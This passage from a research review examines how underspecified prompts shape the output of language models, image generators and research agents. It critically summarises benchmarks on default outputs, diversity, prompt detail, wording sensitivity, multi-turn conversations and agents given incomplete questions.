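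Higher temperatures helped only up to a point. At a temperature of 2, about one in seven of GPT-4o mini's words was gibberish. The personas made the test easier for the models by supplying detail that an ordinary open request would leave out.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites an experiment by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' answers on standard creativity tests were substantially more alike than people's. Chatbots tend to lay out their answers in similar ways, which could explain some of the resemblance between models, but the models' answers were still substantially more alike after the researchers controlled for the structure of the responses.

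It is fairly well established that language models give more uniform answers than groups of people do, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The measured difference depends heavily on whether the group is compared with one model or several, and no one has calibrated the similarity scores against human judgments of whether two answers express the same idea.

### Counting attributes in pictures

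Pictures are easier to measure in one way, because researchers can list the features that might vary and count them. Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) did this early on in *GRADE*, using 720,000 pictures of 100 everyday concepts from 12 image generators. For example, a prompt mentioned a cookie without giving its shape, and GPT-4o reported the shape in each picture. In one case, 98 percent of the cookies were round. The researchers scored variety by entropy, scaled so that 0 means every picture has the same shape and 1 means all the listed shapes are equally common. The most varied generators scored 0.64 on average, and FLUX.1-dev, one of the newest, scored 0.47.

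A score below 1 is not a fault in itself, since most real cookies are round. It matters more whether a generator's pictures are less varied than its training pictures. Rassin and colleagues checked this for three early versions of Stable Diffusion by finding training captions that mentioned a concept but left out the attribute. The training pictures with those captions had an average entropy of 0.64 or 0.65, and the pictures generated from the same captions scored 0.62 to 0.68. These early models therefore reproduced the patterns in their training data with little exaggeration. There is no such comparison for the newer generators with lower scores.

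GRADE measures only what a model produces when the prompt leaves an attribute unspecified. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether the same model can produce the attribute on request. The name stands for "Does-It Metric" and "Can-It Metric".

The benchmark is built from captions in COCO, a public collection of photographs of everyday scenes, and covers 30 concepts such as dogs, tables and refrigerators. A language model removed any attributes of the main object from each caption, so that "A wooden table in a living room" became "A table in a living room". This gave 930 coarse prompts. The language model then added attributes one at a time, as in "A metal table in a living room", which gave 14,641 dense prompts covering 494 attributes. It skipped combinations that would sound unnatural, so the benchmark leaves out bizarre scenes.

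Each generator drew 30 pictures for every dense prompt and the same total number for the coarse ones. A vision-language model, which takes both a picture and a text as input, then acted as judge. For each picture $i$ and each attribute $a$, it estimated the probability $s(i, a)$ that the answer to a question like "Does this figure show a metal table?" is yes. The researchers compared each attribute with its rivals of the same type, so metal competed with wood and glass but not with round. For a prompt $p$ with $n$ pictures and a set $A$ of rival attributes, the score is

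$$S(p, a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} s(i, a) \;-\; \frac{1}{n\,(|A| - 1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{a' \neq a} s(i, a')$$

The first term is how strongly the pictures show the attribute, and the second is how strongly they show the average rival. The two summary scores are

$$\text{Does-It} = 1 - \operatorname{mean}\,\lvert S(p_{\text{coarse}}, a)\rvert, \qquad \text{Can-It} = \operatorname{mean}\, S(p_{\text{dense}}, a)$$

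where the dense prompt is always one that asks for $a$.

Suppose refrigerators come in white, red and black, and the judge makes no mistakes. If a coarse prompt always yields white ones, then white scores 1, while red and black each score −0.5. The average absolute value of these scores is 0.67, so the Does-It score is 0.33. If the three colours come up equally often, every score is 0 and the Does-It score is 1. When the user asks for a red refrigerator, the Can-It score is 1 if all the pictures show a red one, and −0.5 if they all show a white one.

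A real model, LDM2.1, behaved much like this. It seldom drew coloured refrigerators when the prompt named no colour, but drew them readily when it did. Similarly, without more specific instructions, all the generators mostly drew passenger aircraft, wooden tables and perched birds, but some could draw military aircraft, glass tables and flying birds on request. The theory of open requests predicts this, since naming an option removes its competitors.

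| Model | Parameters | Does-It | Can-It |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDM2.1 | 1.5 billion | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int | 1.9 billion | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| LDM3.5L | 8.1 billion | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 0.785 | 0.326 |

Teotia and colleagues interpret these results as a trade-off in which larger models follow requests more closely but produce less varied outputs when requests give little detail. The evidence that size is the cause is weak. The study compares only four models, which also differ in design and training data, and the largest follows requests less well than the second largest. The Does-It scores also span just 0.03.

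Guidance gives cleaner evidence because the researchers could change it while keeping the model fixed. Raising Flow-Int's guidance from 2 to 7.5 increased its Can-It score from 0.261 to 0.315 and lowered its Does-It score from 0.839 to 0.802. This drop was larger than the difference in Does-It score between the smallest and largest models.

The absolute value of the Does-It score is hard to interpret. With $k$ rival attributes and a perfect judge, a model that always draws the same one scores $1 - 2/k$. This is 0.33 for three colours but 0.8 for ten, so a model that only repeats itself can still score high when the list is long. Averaged over this benchmark, such a model would score about 0.4. The score also doesn't distinguish an even mixture of attributes from a complete absence, because if the judge detects none of the listed attributes in any picture, every $S$ is 0 and the model gets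 a perfect 1. Rassin and colleagues found a related pattern with their own measure, in which the generators that most often omitted the requested object also had the most varied output.

### Where the defaults come from

Teotia and colleagues also traced the defaults to the training images. They used a version of Flow-Int trained only on CC12M, a public set of captioned images, and picked out the training images that showed each concept. They scored these the same way as the generated images. Across all concept-attribute pairs, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85. Bowls, for example, were mostly ceramic and seldom wooden in both sets of images.

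A high correlation shows that the model tends to produce what is common in its training data, but not that the proportions match. The correlation would be just as high if the generator had doubled every imbalance in the data. Sharpening also leaves the most common options the most common, so the result is compatible with either faithful copying or exaggeration. Flying birds were one exception to the pattern. They were fairly common in the training images, but the model rarely drew one unless the prompt asked for it, so adding more pictures of them might not be enough to change the default.

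Some models produced an attribute by default but struggled to produce it on request. LDM3.5L drew birds with closed wings in response to coarse prompts but had difficulty when the prompt specified closed wings. Flow-Int had the same problem with full refrigerators. Most of the models had trouble distinguishing "open" from "closed" in a prompt, even though their default output included both open and closed objects.

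These models can evidently draw a full refrigerator, so the failure is in linking the word to the feature. Captions may be part of the reason. Rassin and colleagues point out that people seldom write down what is obvious, so a photograph of a yellow banana is usually captioned "banana". If few captions describe a refrigerator as full, a model could learn what full refrigerators look like without learning to connect them with the word. No one has tested this explanation. The judge could also have scored some pictures wrongly, since it too has to tell open from closed, but the example pictures that Teotia and colleagues show fit their scores.

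Explicit absence was difficult for every model. Prompts for a bed without pillows or without a blanket tended to produce pillows and blankets.

### Symbols for abstract words

A word like "freedom" leaves even more open than "refrigerator" because it has no standard appearance, so the generator has to choose a scene or symbol for it. In *ACVA-Bench*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) gave six image generators 150 Chinese abstract words. Each prompt contained only the word and a request for an image that expresses it and includes no text. Each model drew three images per word, which made 2,700 images across the six models.

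The researchers wrote questions for each word based on dictionary definitions, and a vision-language model answered them for each picture. For "loyalty", the questions include whether one party shows sustained support for another, so a picture of two people just standing together would not be enough. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 passed on 90.4 percent of its pictures, and the weakest model, NextStep-1.1, on 10.2 percent. Words for acts of communication, such as "excuse" and "criticism", were harder on average than words for physical properties.

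GPT-Image-2 was also the least varied of the six. It kept drawing wedding rings and hearts for "marriage" and a bird in flight for "freedom". For 112 of its 150 words, the pictures varied little in either appearance or metaphor. NextStep-1.1's pictures looked much more varied, but for 31.3 percent of its words they differed only in style and composition, not in metaphor. Comparing only the pictures' appearance would not have revealed this.

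Across the six models, those that expressed a word better generally produced less varied pictures. Part of this is probably unavoidable, because there are more ways to miss a meaning than to convey it. Three pictures per word are very few for judging variety, but a pattern repeated over 112 words is unlikely to be an accident. It is less clear which component is responsible, since in a commercial system the wedding rings may come from the language model that rewrites the prompt.

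Wang and colleagues also tested whether the pictures for related words could be told apart. For 30 pairs of near-synonyms, they showed another vision-language model single pictures and asked which of the two words had produced each one. It chose correctly in 81.5 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It was always right for "marriage" and "family", because weddings and households look different. For "oath" and "promise" it was right only 47.2 percent of the time, because both words produced pictures of handshakes, raised hands and contracts, which don't distinguish a solemn public commitment from an ordinary one.

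The generators may still be able to tell an oath from a promise. A human illustrator limited to one picture and no text might do no better, and the benchmark has no human drawings for comparison. The automatic judges are also imperfect. On 90 pictures that people also scored, the judges' adequacy scores had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human scores, compared with 0.62 between one person and another. Qwen-Image's results are odd enough to suggest caution. It passed the adequacy test on only 12.7 percent of its pictures but had the highest score in the near-synonym test, at 90.6 percent.

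### Loops of pictures and captions

Another way to see what a model produces by default is to feed its output back to it. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (*Patterns*, 2025), Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau connected two models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a prompt, and LLaVA, a model that describes images, wrote a description of at most 50 words, which became the next prompt. They ran the loop for 100 rounds from each of 100 deliberately dissimilar starting prompts, at each of seven temperatures for LLaVA, for 700 runs in total.

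The subjects drifted quickly. One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents for a fragile peace deal. It moved to people reading in a library, then to the library's architecture, and ended with a luxurious red room. The researchers call the result "visual elevator music" and sorted the final descriptions from all 700 runs into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, city streets at night and palatial interiors.

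A loop can produce this even if a single request almost never does, because a small bias that is hard to notice in any one picture accumulates over many rounds. Suppose that in each round, a picture without a lighthouse has a 2 percent chance of turning into a lighthouse, and a lighthouse has a 1 percent chance of turning into something else (the numbers are invented). Then 2 percent of the runs show a lighthouse after one round, about 63 percent after 100 rounds, and two thirds in the long run.

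The loop also discards the user's request after the first round, and from then on the models work only from the latest picture or its description. If a detail has a 95 percent chance of surviving each round, it has about a 0.6 percent chance of surviving all 100. This loss doesn't occur when a person asks for a picture of a prime minister and gets one. The loops therefore show where the models drift when no request constrains them, which is a more extreme condition than a vague prompt.

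Much of the drift seems to come from the descriptions. When Hintze and colleagues combined four image generators with four describing models, the choice of describing model accounted for 13.6 percent of the variation in how far the text moved at each step, while the choice of image generator accounted for 0.2 percent. The 50-word limit may have added to the effect, since it forces the describing model to leave things out. Stories and pictures also drift when people pass them along a chain from memory, moving toward what those people find familiar.

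The figure of 12 groups deserves less weight than it has received. Hintze and colleagues used a standard method that divides a collection into groups and sets their number at the point where adding more stops helping much. This gave 12 groups for all the runs together, but between 14 and 20 for each temperature separately. Some of the 12 are also very broad, such as one for sports and action and another for landscapes and animals. The final pictures are clearly more conventional than the starting prompts, but the paper's description of them as "nearly identical" is too strong.

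Other loops have given different results. *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports no general tendency to converge within 40 rounds. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), successive pictures mostly had a similarity above 0.75 from the second round on, so each run soon settled, but runs with different starting points could still settle on different kinds of picture. How far a loop drifts, and whether it ends at a lighthouse, probably depends a good deal on the models and on how much each description is allowed to carry over.

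## Text experiments that change the detail or the wording of a prompt

To measure how much a different prompt would change a model's output, researchers send the model several versions of the same request and compare the results. Measurements of default output don't show this. Text suits this method because many results are easy to check. For example, researchers can run tests on a program or check whether a trip plan mentions visas.

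### Requirements that the prompt leaves out

Yang and colleagues, who illustrated underspecification with a trip advisor that never mentioned visas, tested how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising on trips and writing product descriptions. GPT-4o proposed candidates based on published prompts, ways the task might go wrong and mistakes in the outputs of smaller models. The researchers kept those that at least one of three human annotators considered important. Each prompt stated only ten of the 20 requirements, rotated so that every requirement appeared equally often. Short scripts or a language model then checked which requirements the outputs met. The language model's judgments matched human ones 95.6 percent of the time.

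Across GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, outputs met a requirement 22.6 percent less often on average when the prompt omitted it, and 93.1 percent less often in the worst case. Yet in 41.1 percent of cases, outputs met the omitted requirement at least 98 percent of the time, which Yang and colleagues count as guessing it. This rate was 70.7 percent for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but 22.9 percent for conditional requirements, such as warning about the weather.

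A model meets an unstated requirement when its default happens to match what the user wants. A summary at the top suits nearly any explanation, so training has probably made it a default, whereas a weather warning is useful for some trips and clutter for others. The models also met 65.2 percent of the requirements from developers' own prompts when those requirements were left out. Developers therefore seem to write many instructions for things the model would have done anyway.

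Relying on a default is also risky because it can change while the prompt stays the same. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. After an update, compliance fell by more than 20 percent for 5.9 percent of the requirements omitted from the prompt, almost twice the share for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for output that was easy to skim, one version of GPT-4o was 48 percent less likely to produce it than a version dated less than three months earlier.

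The exact percentages depend on the list of requirements, which are plausible wishes rather than complaints from real users. The gap between format and conditional requirements is so wide that it would probably appear with a different list too.

### How far more detail helps

Programming experiments show most clearly what happens as a prompt gets longer. In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) used 164 short Python problems from the HumanEval benchmark and 120 harder scientific computing problems from the ParEval benchmark. Half of the ParEval problems require OpenMP, a system for splitting a calculation among several processor cores. For each problem, GPT-4.1 wrote a very detailed description, and another model condensed it into summaries of 10 to 200 words. The researchers also made shorter versions by deleting paragraphs or blocks of sentences.

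The largest Qwen2.5-Coder model in the study solved 28 percent of the HumanEval problems when given only the function's name and inputs. It solved 80 percent with a 50-word summary, 86 percent with 100 words and 92 percent with 200 words, but only 86 percent with the full description. On the OpenMP problems, the same model kept improving beyond 200 words. It solved 48 percent without a description, 80 percent with 200 words and 97 percent with the full text, compared with 67 percent for the benchmark's original prompts.

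Zi and colleagues take this as evidence that models can handle parallel programming if the prompt is detailed enough. That is true in a sense, but GPT-4.1 wrote the full descriptions from the correct solution and explained it step by step. The researchers also edited or regenerated 19 of the 60 OpenMP descriptions so that this same Qwen model would pass, so its 97 percent is partly a result of the experiment's design. A prompt can give more detail about the goal or about the method, and these descriptions gave so much of the method that a user who could write one would already have worked out much of the solution.

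To find out which details matter, the researchers had a language model label the contents of each summary. Longer summaries much more often specified the inputs and outputs, covered unusual cases such as an empty list, and broke the work into steps. Mentions of a particular algorithm or data structure increased less. This suggests which details might be worth a programmer's effort, but the researchers did not remove one kind of detail at a time. Nearly every kind becomes more common as a summary gets longer, so frequency alone cannot show which ones are useful.

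The benefit of detail also seems to depend on the task. In *DETAIL Matters*, Kim (2025) had GPT-4 write 30 detailed reasoning problems and then rewrite each in a moderately detailed and a vague version. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 60 percent on the vague versions to 83 percent on the detailed ones, and o3-mini's rose from 34 to 68 percent. The gain was 47 percentage points for mathematical problems and only 2 for decisions about what to do in a given situation.

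This is weak evidence, because there were only six problems of each type and nobody checked them by hand. Making the problems vaguer may also have changed their answers, because the instruction was to keep the core question but "remove guidance and constraints", and a mathematical problem that loses a constraint may no longer have the same answer. A model could then reason correctly and still miss the original answer. Some of the 47 points may therefore reflect information missing from the problems.

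### An inverted U

Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, found that quality rose and then fell as prompts became more detailed. They asked 20 open models to fill gaps of one to three sentences in stories, news reports and encyclopedia articles, using five levels of detail in the instructions. GPT-4.1-mini graded the quality of the results, and software measured how closely they resembled the missing text.

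| Level | Prompt | Quality (1 to 5) | Resemblance (average of five measures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the text with its gap | 3.70 | 0.298 |
| 1 | A brief instruction | 3.76 | 0.345 |
| 2 | A paragraph explaining the task | 3.80 | 0.348 |
| 3 | A bulleted list of subtasks | 3.78 | 0.344 |
| 4 | The list plus worked examples | 3.64 | 0.295 |

Most of the gain came from having any instruction at all. The drop at the last level is harder to interpret, because that level adds examples from other texts but no further detail about the task. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the examples drew the models' attention away from the surrounding story. If so, a longer explanation without examples might not have caused the drop.

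The average curve also hides many differences between models. Four of the 20, including Llama-3.3-70B, got their best quality score with no instruction. Two of the larger ones, Mistral-small and Gemma-2-27B, improved when the prompt included examples. One very small model, whose score fell by a full point, accounts for more than a quarter of the total decline. The average quality scores all lie within 0.16 of each other, and the grader's scores agreed only moderately with those of two human annotators (rank correlations of about 0.6 and 0.56). The evidence for the fall is therefore weaker than the evidence for the rise and the plateau.

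### Why more detail can hurt

Yang and colleagues have better evidence for the downward side of the curve, because they added only requirements to the prompt. When a prompt stated a single requirement, the outputs met it 98.7 percent of the time. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o met each one 85.0 percent of the time on average, and Llama-3.3-70B 79.7 percent, a loss of 19 percentage points.

A longer list of requirements makes a perfect answer rarer even if the model handles each item as well as before. If failures were independent, a model that met each of 19 requirements 98.7 percent of the time would meet all of them about 78 percent of the time. At 85 percent each, that falls to about 5 percent. The drop to 78 percent comes from the length of the list alone, and the further drop to 5 percent comes from the requirements interfering with one another.

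Some requirements interfere with each other because they conflict. For example, a product description that has to be easy to skim may not have room for everything the other formatting rules require. But many requirements did worse without an obvious conflict. The instruction to use analogies and examples lost 81.3 percent on GPT-4o, and the one to mention transport options lost 63.9 percent on Llama. Yang and colleagues attribute these losses to a limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

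A shorter prompt can avoid some of this. Yang and colleagues used software to search for the best subset of the 19 requirements to include in Llama's prompt, then scored the outputs on all the requirements, stated or not. The search dropped slightly more than half of them and shortened the prompts by 41 to 45 percent. The average score still rose, by 8.7 percentage points for product descriptions, 1.9 for code explanations and 0.7 for trip advice. Only the gain for product descriptions is clearly larger than the variation between prompts. The most frequently dropped requirements concerned format, which models tend to get right by default.

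An instruction can also limit a model's freedom in ways the user didn't want. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. One prompt forbade titles and colons, a restriction on format rather than content. The models obeyed almost perfectly, but without their usual layouts they settled on the same phrasings, with more than 100 exact copies of common ideas such as building a miniature greenhouse. The share of unique ideas fell by 5.9 percentage points, though originality scores did not fall. Because the study counted only exact repeats, part of the drop in unique ideas may reflect plainer wording rather than a narrower range of ideas.

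### The prompt's share of the variation

The main purpose of the plastic bottle experiment was to compare the influence of the prompt with that of the model and of chance. Haase and colleagues wrote ten prompts and ran each one 100 times on each of the 12 models. Software scored the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5 and counted them. The score $Y_{mpr}$ for model $m$, prompt $p$ and run $r$ is then a sum:

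$$Y_{mpr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \epsilon_{mpr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_p$ are how far the model and the prompt each depart from it. The term $(\alpha\beta)_{mp}$ covers prompts that suit some models better than others, and $\epsilon_{mpr}$ is the remaining difference between runs of the same prompt on the same model. Each term's share of the total variance shows how much that term matters.

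| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Pairing of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The standard deviation in originality between prompts was almost twice that between repeated runs of one prompt. For the number of ideas, it was only about a third of that between repeated runs. None of the prompts asked for a particular number, so the models produced their default numbers, which ranged from about 14 ideas to more than 150. A prompt that asked for 20 ideas would surely have had a large effect on the number produced.

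These shares depend on which prompts Haase and colleagues wrote. Three prompts raised originality. One addressed the model as the most creative person on the planet, one included an instruction to think across fields such as art and survival, and one included an instruction to avoid generic ideas. Adding an example or asking the model to think step by step made no significant difference. Four more prompts changed only the phrasing, the format, the order of the information or the spelling, and they scored about the same as the baseline. Most of the 36 percent seems to come from the instructions in the prompts, and very little from their wording or format. The prompt's share would have been much smaller if the researchers had tested only rewordings.

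The experiment used only one object, and the automatic scorer tended to give longer ideas higher marks. Correcting for length did not change the ranking of the best models.

### Rewording a prompt without changing its content

Rewording the prompt made little difference in the plastic bottle example, but earlier research had found very large effects from changes to prompts. In 2023, Sclar, Choi and colleagues showed that changing the separators, spacing or capital letters in a prompt could considerably change a model's accuracy. Others found that a change of format could alter how models ranked against each other. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, labelling the options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open models.

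Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that the scoring method caused the apparent sensitivity to prompts. On multiple-choice tests, researchers often compare the probabilities a model assigns to the options and take the most probable one as its choice, instead of letting it write an answer. If the model would have started its answer with "The correct option is", none of the options is a likely next word, and the comparison may have little to do with the answer it would have given.

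Hua and colleagues tested 12 prompt templates on seven models and six benchmarks. With the usual scoring, Gemma-2, a small Google model, scored between 25 and 90 percent on ARC-Challenge depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the model wrote out its answers and another language model judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematical problems, a rule-based scorer that recognises equivalent formulas gave rankings about as stable as the judge's.

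This removes most of the evidence that wording changes a model's average score, but individual answers still changed. Human annotators judged one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. They reached the same verdict for every template on only 73 percent of the questions, and on 52 percent of those from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. The average can stay steady because some answers go from wrong to right while others go from right to wrong.

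Hua and colleagues treat the 73 percent as a sign of robustness, and it partly is. If each of the 12 templates independently had only a 2.6 percent chance of changing the verdict, they would still disagree on 27 percent of questions. But errors that cancel out across a benchmark don't help a person who asks one question in one wording.

Missing information explains another part of the effect. Pecher and colleagues measured this by writing ten prompts with clear instructions and ten minimal prompts without instructions for each of seven datasets. They tested five small models, each in two versions. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 percent across the minimal prompts but by only 2 to 3 percent across those with instructions. Instructions raised average accuracy by only 3 percent, so their main effect was to make the results depend less on the exact wording.

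The model's probabilities show why. Given a minimal prompt, Llama-3.1-8B typically assigned the permitted answers probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-31}$. Its scored answer was therefore the least unlikely of several extremely unlikely words, and any small change in wording can change which word that is.

Pecher and colleagues also trained a classifier to read the correct answer from the model's internal activity. For sentiment and news topics, it did almost as well with minimal prompts as with instructions, so the model's internal activity evidently contained the relevant information, but the minimal prompts failed to elicit it. On the multiple-choice questions, the classifier was about 10 percent less accurate with minimal prompts, so the missing instructions affected the model's internal processing on that task.

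Instructions did not always help, and on the news dataset they lowered accuracy for model versions that had not been trained to follow them. Adding two worked examples per category was the most reliable remedy, although examples had made things worse in the story experiment. This difference makes sense if examples mainly show what kind of answer is wanted. They can show a classifier the permitted labels, but the right sentence for a gap in a story depends on that story.

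### The same content over several messages

People often reveal what they want a little at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) tests how this affects models by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one problem, a boy can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. In the first message, the user asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready, and later messages supply the rest. If the melting rate comes last, a model that answers as soon as it has enough numbers will say three hours and must then revise its answer to five.

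"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" describes more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. The models performed 39 percent worse on average than when they received the complete instruction. When they received the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95.1 percent of their performance with the complete instruction, so the rewording that came with the splitting explains little of the loss. GPT-4.1, for instance, wrote correct database queries 93.0 percent of the time from the full instruction, 86.5 percent from the list and 46.0 percent over several messages.

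The design even favoured the conversations, because a model could make several attempts and each conversation ended as soon as it gave a correct answer. But the simulated users never volunteered more than one fact at a time, which is less than most people would. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

Laban and Hayashi ran every conversation ten times to measure both how well a model does on a good run and how much its runs vary. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the scores, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16 percent, while unreliability rose by 112 percent, so the models could often still solve the problem, but much less dependably. They tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on their own mistaken answers.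 By the last message, the user has supplied the same information as in the full instruction, but the model is also working from its own earlier guesses.

Repeating all the earlier pieces of the instruction in every new message recovered only some of the loss. GPT-4o scored 59.1 percent in the ordinary conversations, 65.3 percent with the repetition and 93.0 percent when it received the complete instruction at the start.

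Later work confirms the effect but makes it look less inevitable. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) tested five models and reports that all of them still did worse when information arrived in pieces, by amounts that varied widely with the task and the model. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering and found at least one model that kept nearly all of its performance. Some of the other systems lost accuracy as soon as the question became a set of conversational clues, while others found the right evidence and then failed to use it over several messages.

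*Found in Conversation* (2026) concludes that training can largely close the gap, with only a model's own behaviour on complete prompts as a guide to correct answers. If that holds up, the models already had the skills the tasks required, and their main problem was answering too early. Tool-using agents also have to choose between asking and assuming, but they may act on the assumption.

### Right once and right every time

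The strongest recent models are far more reliable on short questions, but they still make occasional elementary mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a simple rule about letters. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four. The names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture may change within a family, while the reasoning required stays the same. The correct answer can also change, so the variants are not pure rewordings.

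The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of single attempts right. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get all 16 attempts right if it tried each of the four questions in a family four times. By that standard, the same five models averaged 85.8 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4 percent.

Some decline is unavoidable when 16 attempts must all succeed. If each attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8 percent chance of success, all 16 would succeed only about 70 percent of the time. The actual figure is much higher because the model's failures cluster on particular questions. When it attempted the same question four times, it got all four right 97.5 percent of the time, which is almost its score for a single attempt. Its success therefore depended much more on the question than on chance. Across all 18 models, random variation between attempts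 accounted for roughly half of the shortfall.

A model that failed one question in a family of four usually solved the other three. Among the 12 best models, 61 to 85 percent of the families with any failure had failures on exactly one question, and the model solved the others on all six recorded attempts. This is evidence that the model had the underlying skill. But different models often failed on the same question, so unlucky phrasing doesn't necessarily explain the failures. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant, which produced 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three questions together produced 11. That variant was evidently harder, even though human reviewers had checked that its logic matched the rest.

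Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of several earlier models had answered incorrectly, so the failure rates are higher than for ordinary easy questions. Individual human raters solved 90.8 percent of the original questions in the final families, though nobody tested them on the variants. Models had more trouble with seeing than with reading, since 73 percent of their wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture.

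In about 8 percent of wrong answers, the researchers had changed a detail in the question, and the model solved the familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after the researchers had altered the condition on which the answer depends. The prompt stated the altered condition, so missing information cannot explain the mistake.

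## Tests of agents given incomplete instructions

When an instruction leaves something out, an agent with tools such as a web search or a command line can look for the missing fact, ask the user, or act on a guess. Researchers can see which of these it did from the log of its steps, whereas most text experiments record only a final answer. Guessing is also riskier for an agent with tools, since it may delete the wrong folder before anybody reads its reply.

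*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva when two reservations carry that name. Opening both records may not help, because only the user knows which one to cancel. Another user tells the agent to delete a folder and adds that it is empty, which the agent can check for itself. A good agent therefore has to work out whether it can find the information itself or needs to ask the user.

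### Research questions with details removed

Deep research agents search the web and write long reports with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what users leave out of their questions to these agents. Three junior researchers used an open agent called DR Tulu for two weeks and revised their queries when an answer disappointed them. This produced 203 pairs of first and final queries, and in 176 of them the final query added information. Among those 176 pairs, the first query lacked scope, such as a period or a population, in 45 percent, precise terminology in 37 percent, and preferences about the answer in 33 percent.

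These pairs come from only three people and only from queries that had already failed, so they don't show how often users leave something out. They are more useful for learning what is missing when a query fails.

Wen and colleagues then had a language model remove the same kinds of detail from nearly 900 benchmark questions. Three agents answered both versions: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how well it covered what the original question asked for. The scores for complete questions and for questions without any of the three kinds of detail were:

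| Agent | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-Bench | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 → 0.29 | 0.48 → 0.31 | 0.46 → 0.26 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 → 0.33 | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.43 → 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.61 → 0.22 | 0.52 → 0.38 | 0.39 → 0.21 |

Removing only the scope or only the terminology also lowered coverage in most cases. Removing only the preferences usually mattered less.

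Missing details affected citation accuracy less. Only about half of the documents DR Tulu cited supported the claims attached to them, whether the question was complete (50.5 percent) or missing all the details (50.9 percent). For GPT-5.4, the figures were 70.9 and 68.8 percent. Neither change was statistically significant, so the results do not suggest that the agents invented evidence to fill the gaps.

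The fall in coverage is harder to interpret because the judge marked each answer against a question the agent never received. A human expert who saw only the shortened question would lose marks too, and the study has no human answers for comparison. The scores therefore measure how well the agents guessed what the user wanted, so a good report on something else may score low.

### How a narrow question becomes a broad one

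One of the original questions is about the main clinical advantages and safety considerations of using nebulized tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood clot and is inhaled as a mist, to manage bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Given the full question, DR Tulu wrote about bleeding after tonsillectomy, including the care of children and when to return to surgery, and its answer scored 0.83.

Without the surgical context, the question is about inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding in general. DR Tulu wrote mostly about people who cough up blood or bleed into the lungs, with some discussion of nosebleeds and sinus operations. It still covered benefits and safety, but the score fell to 0.42. A doctor treating a patient bleeding after a tonsillectomy would have received a reasonable answer to a broader question, with little warning that anything was missing.

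The agent has to choose a setting for the bleeding, just as an image generator has to choose a colour for a dog, and it probably picks one that is common in the medical literature.

Sometimes the agent's default is right. On another question, about methotrexate for moderate-to-severe atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema), DR Tulu got full marks with or without the words about severity, because its answer discussed severe cases anyway. In a question about purifying biogas, the researchers replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent". The agent still mentioned both original substances, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

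Wen and colleagues used search logs to check whether each word in an agent's searches had appeared in the user's question, an earlier search or a document the agent had already retrieved. When questions were incomplete, fewer words came from the user, and in most cases more came from none of these sources, so these were presumably the model's own guesses. Some of this is unavoidable, since a shorter question has fewer words to reuse. But the agents also retrieved more new documents, which could have supplied the missing terms. Their later searches did not use more terms from those documents, and two of the agents used fewer.

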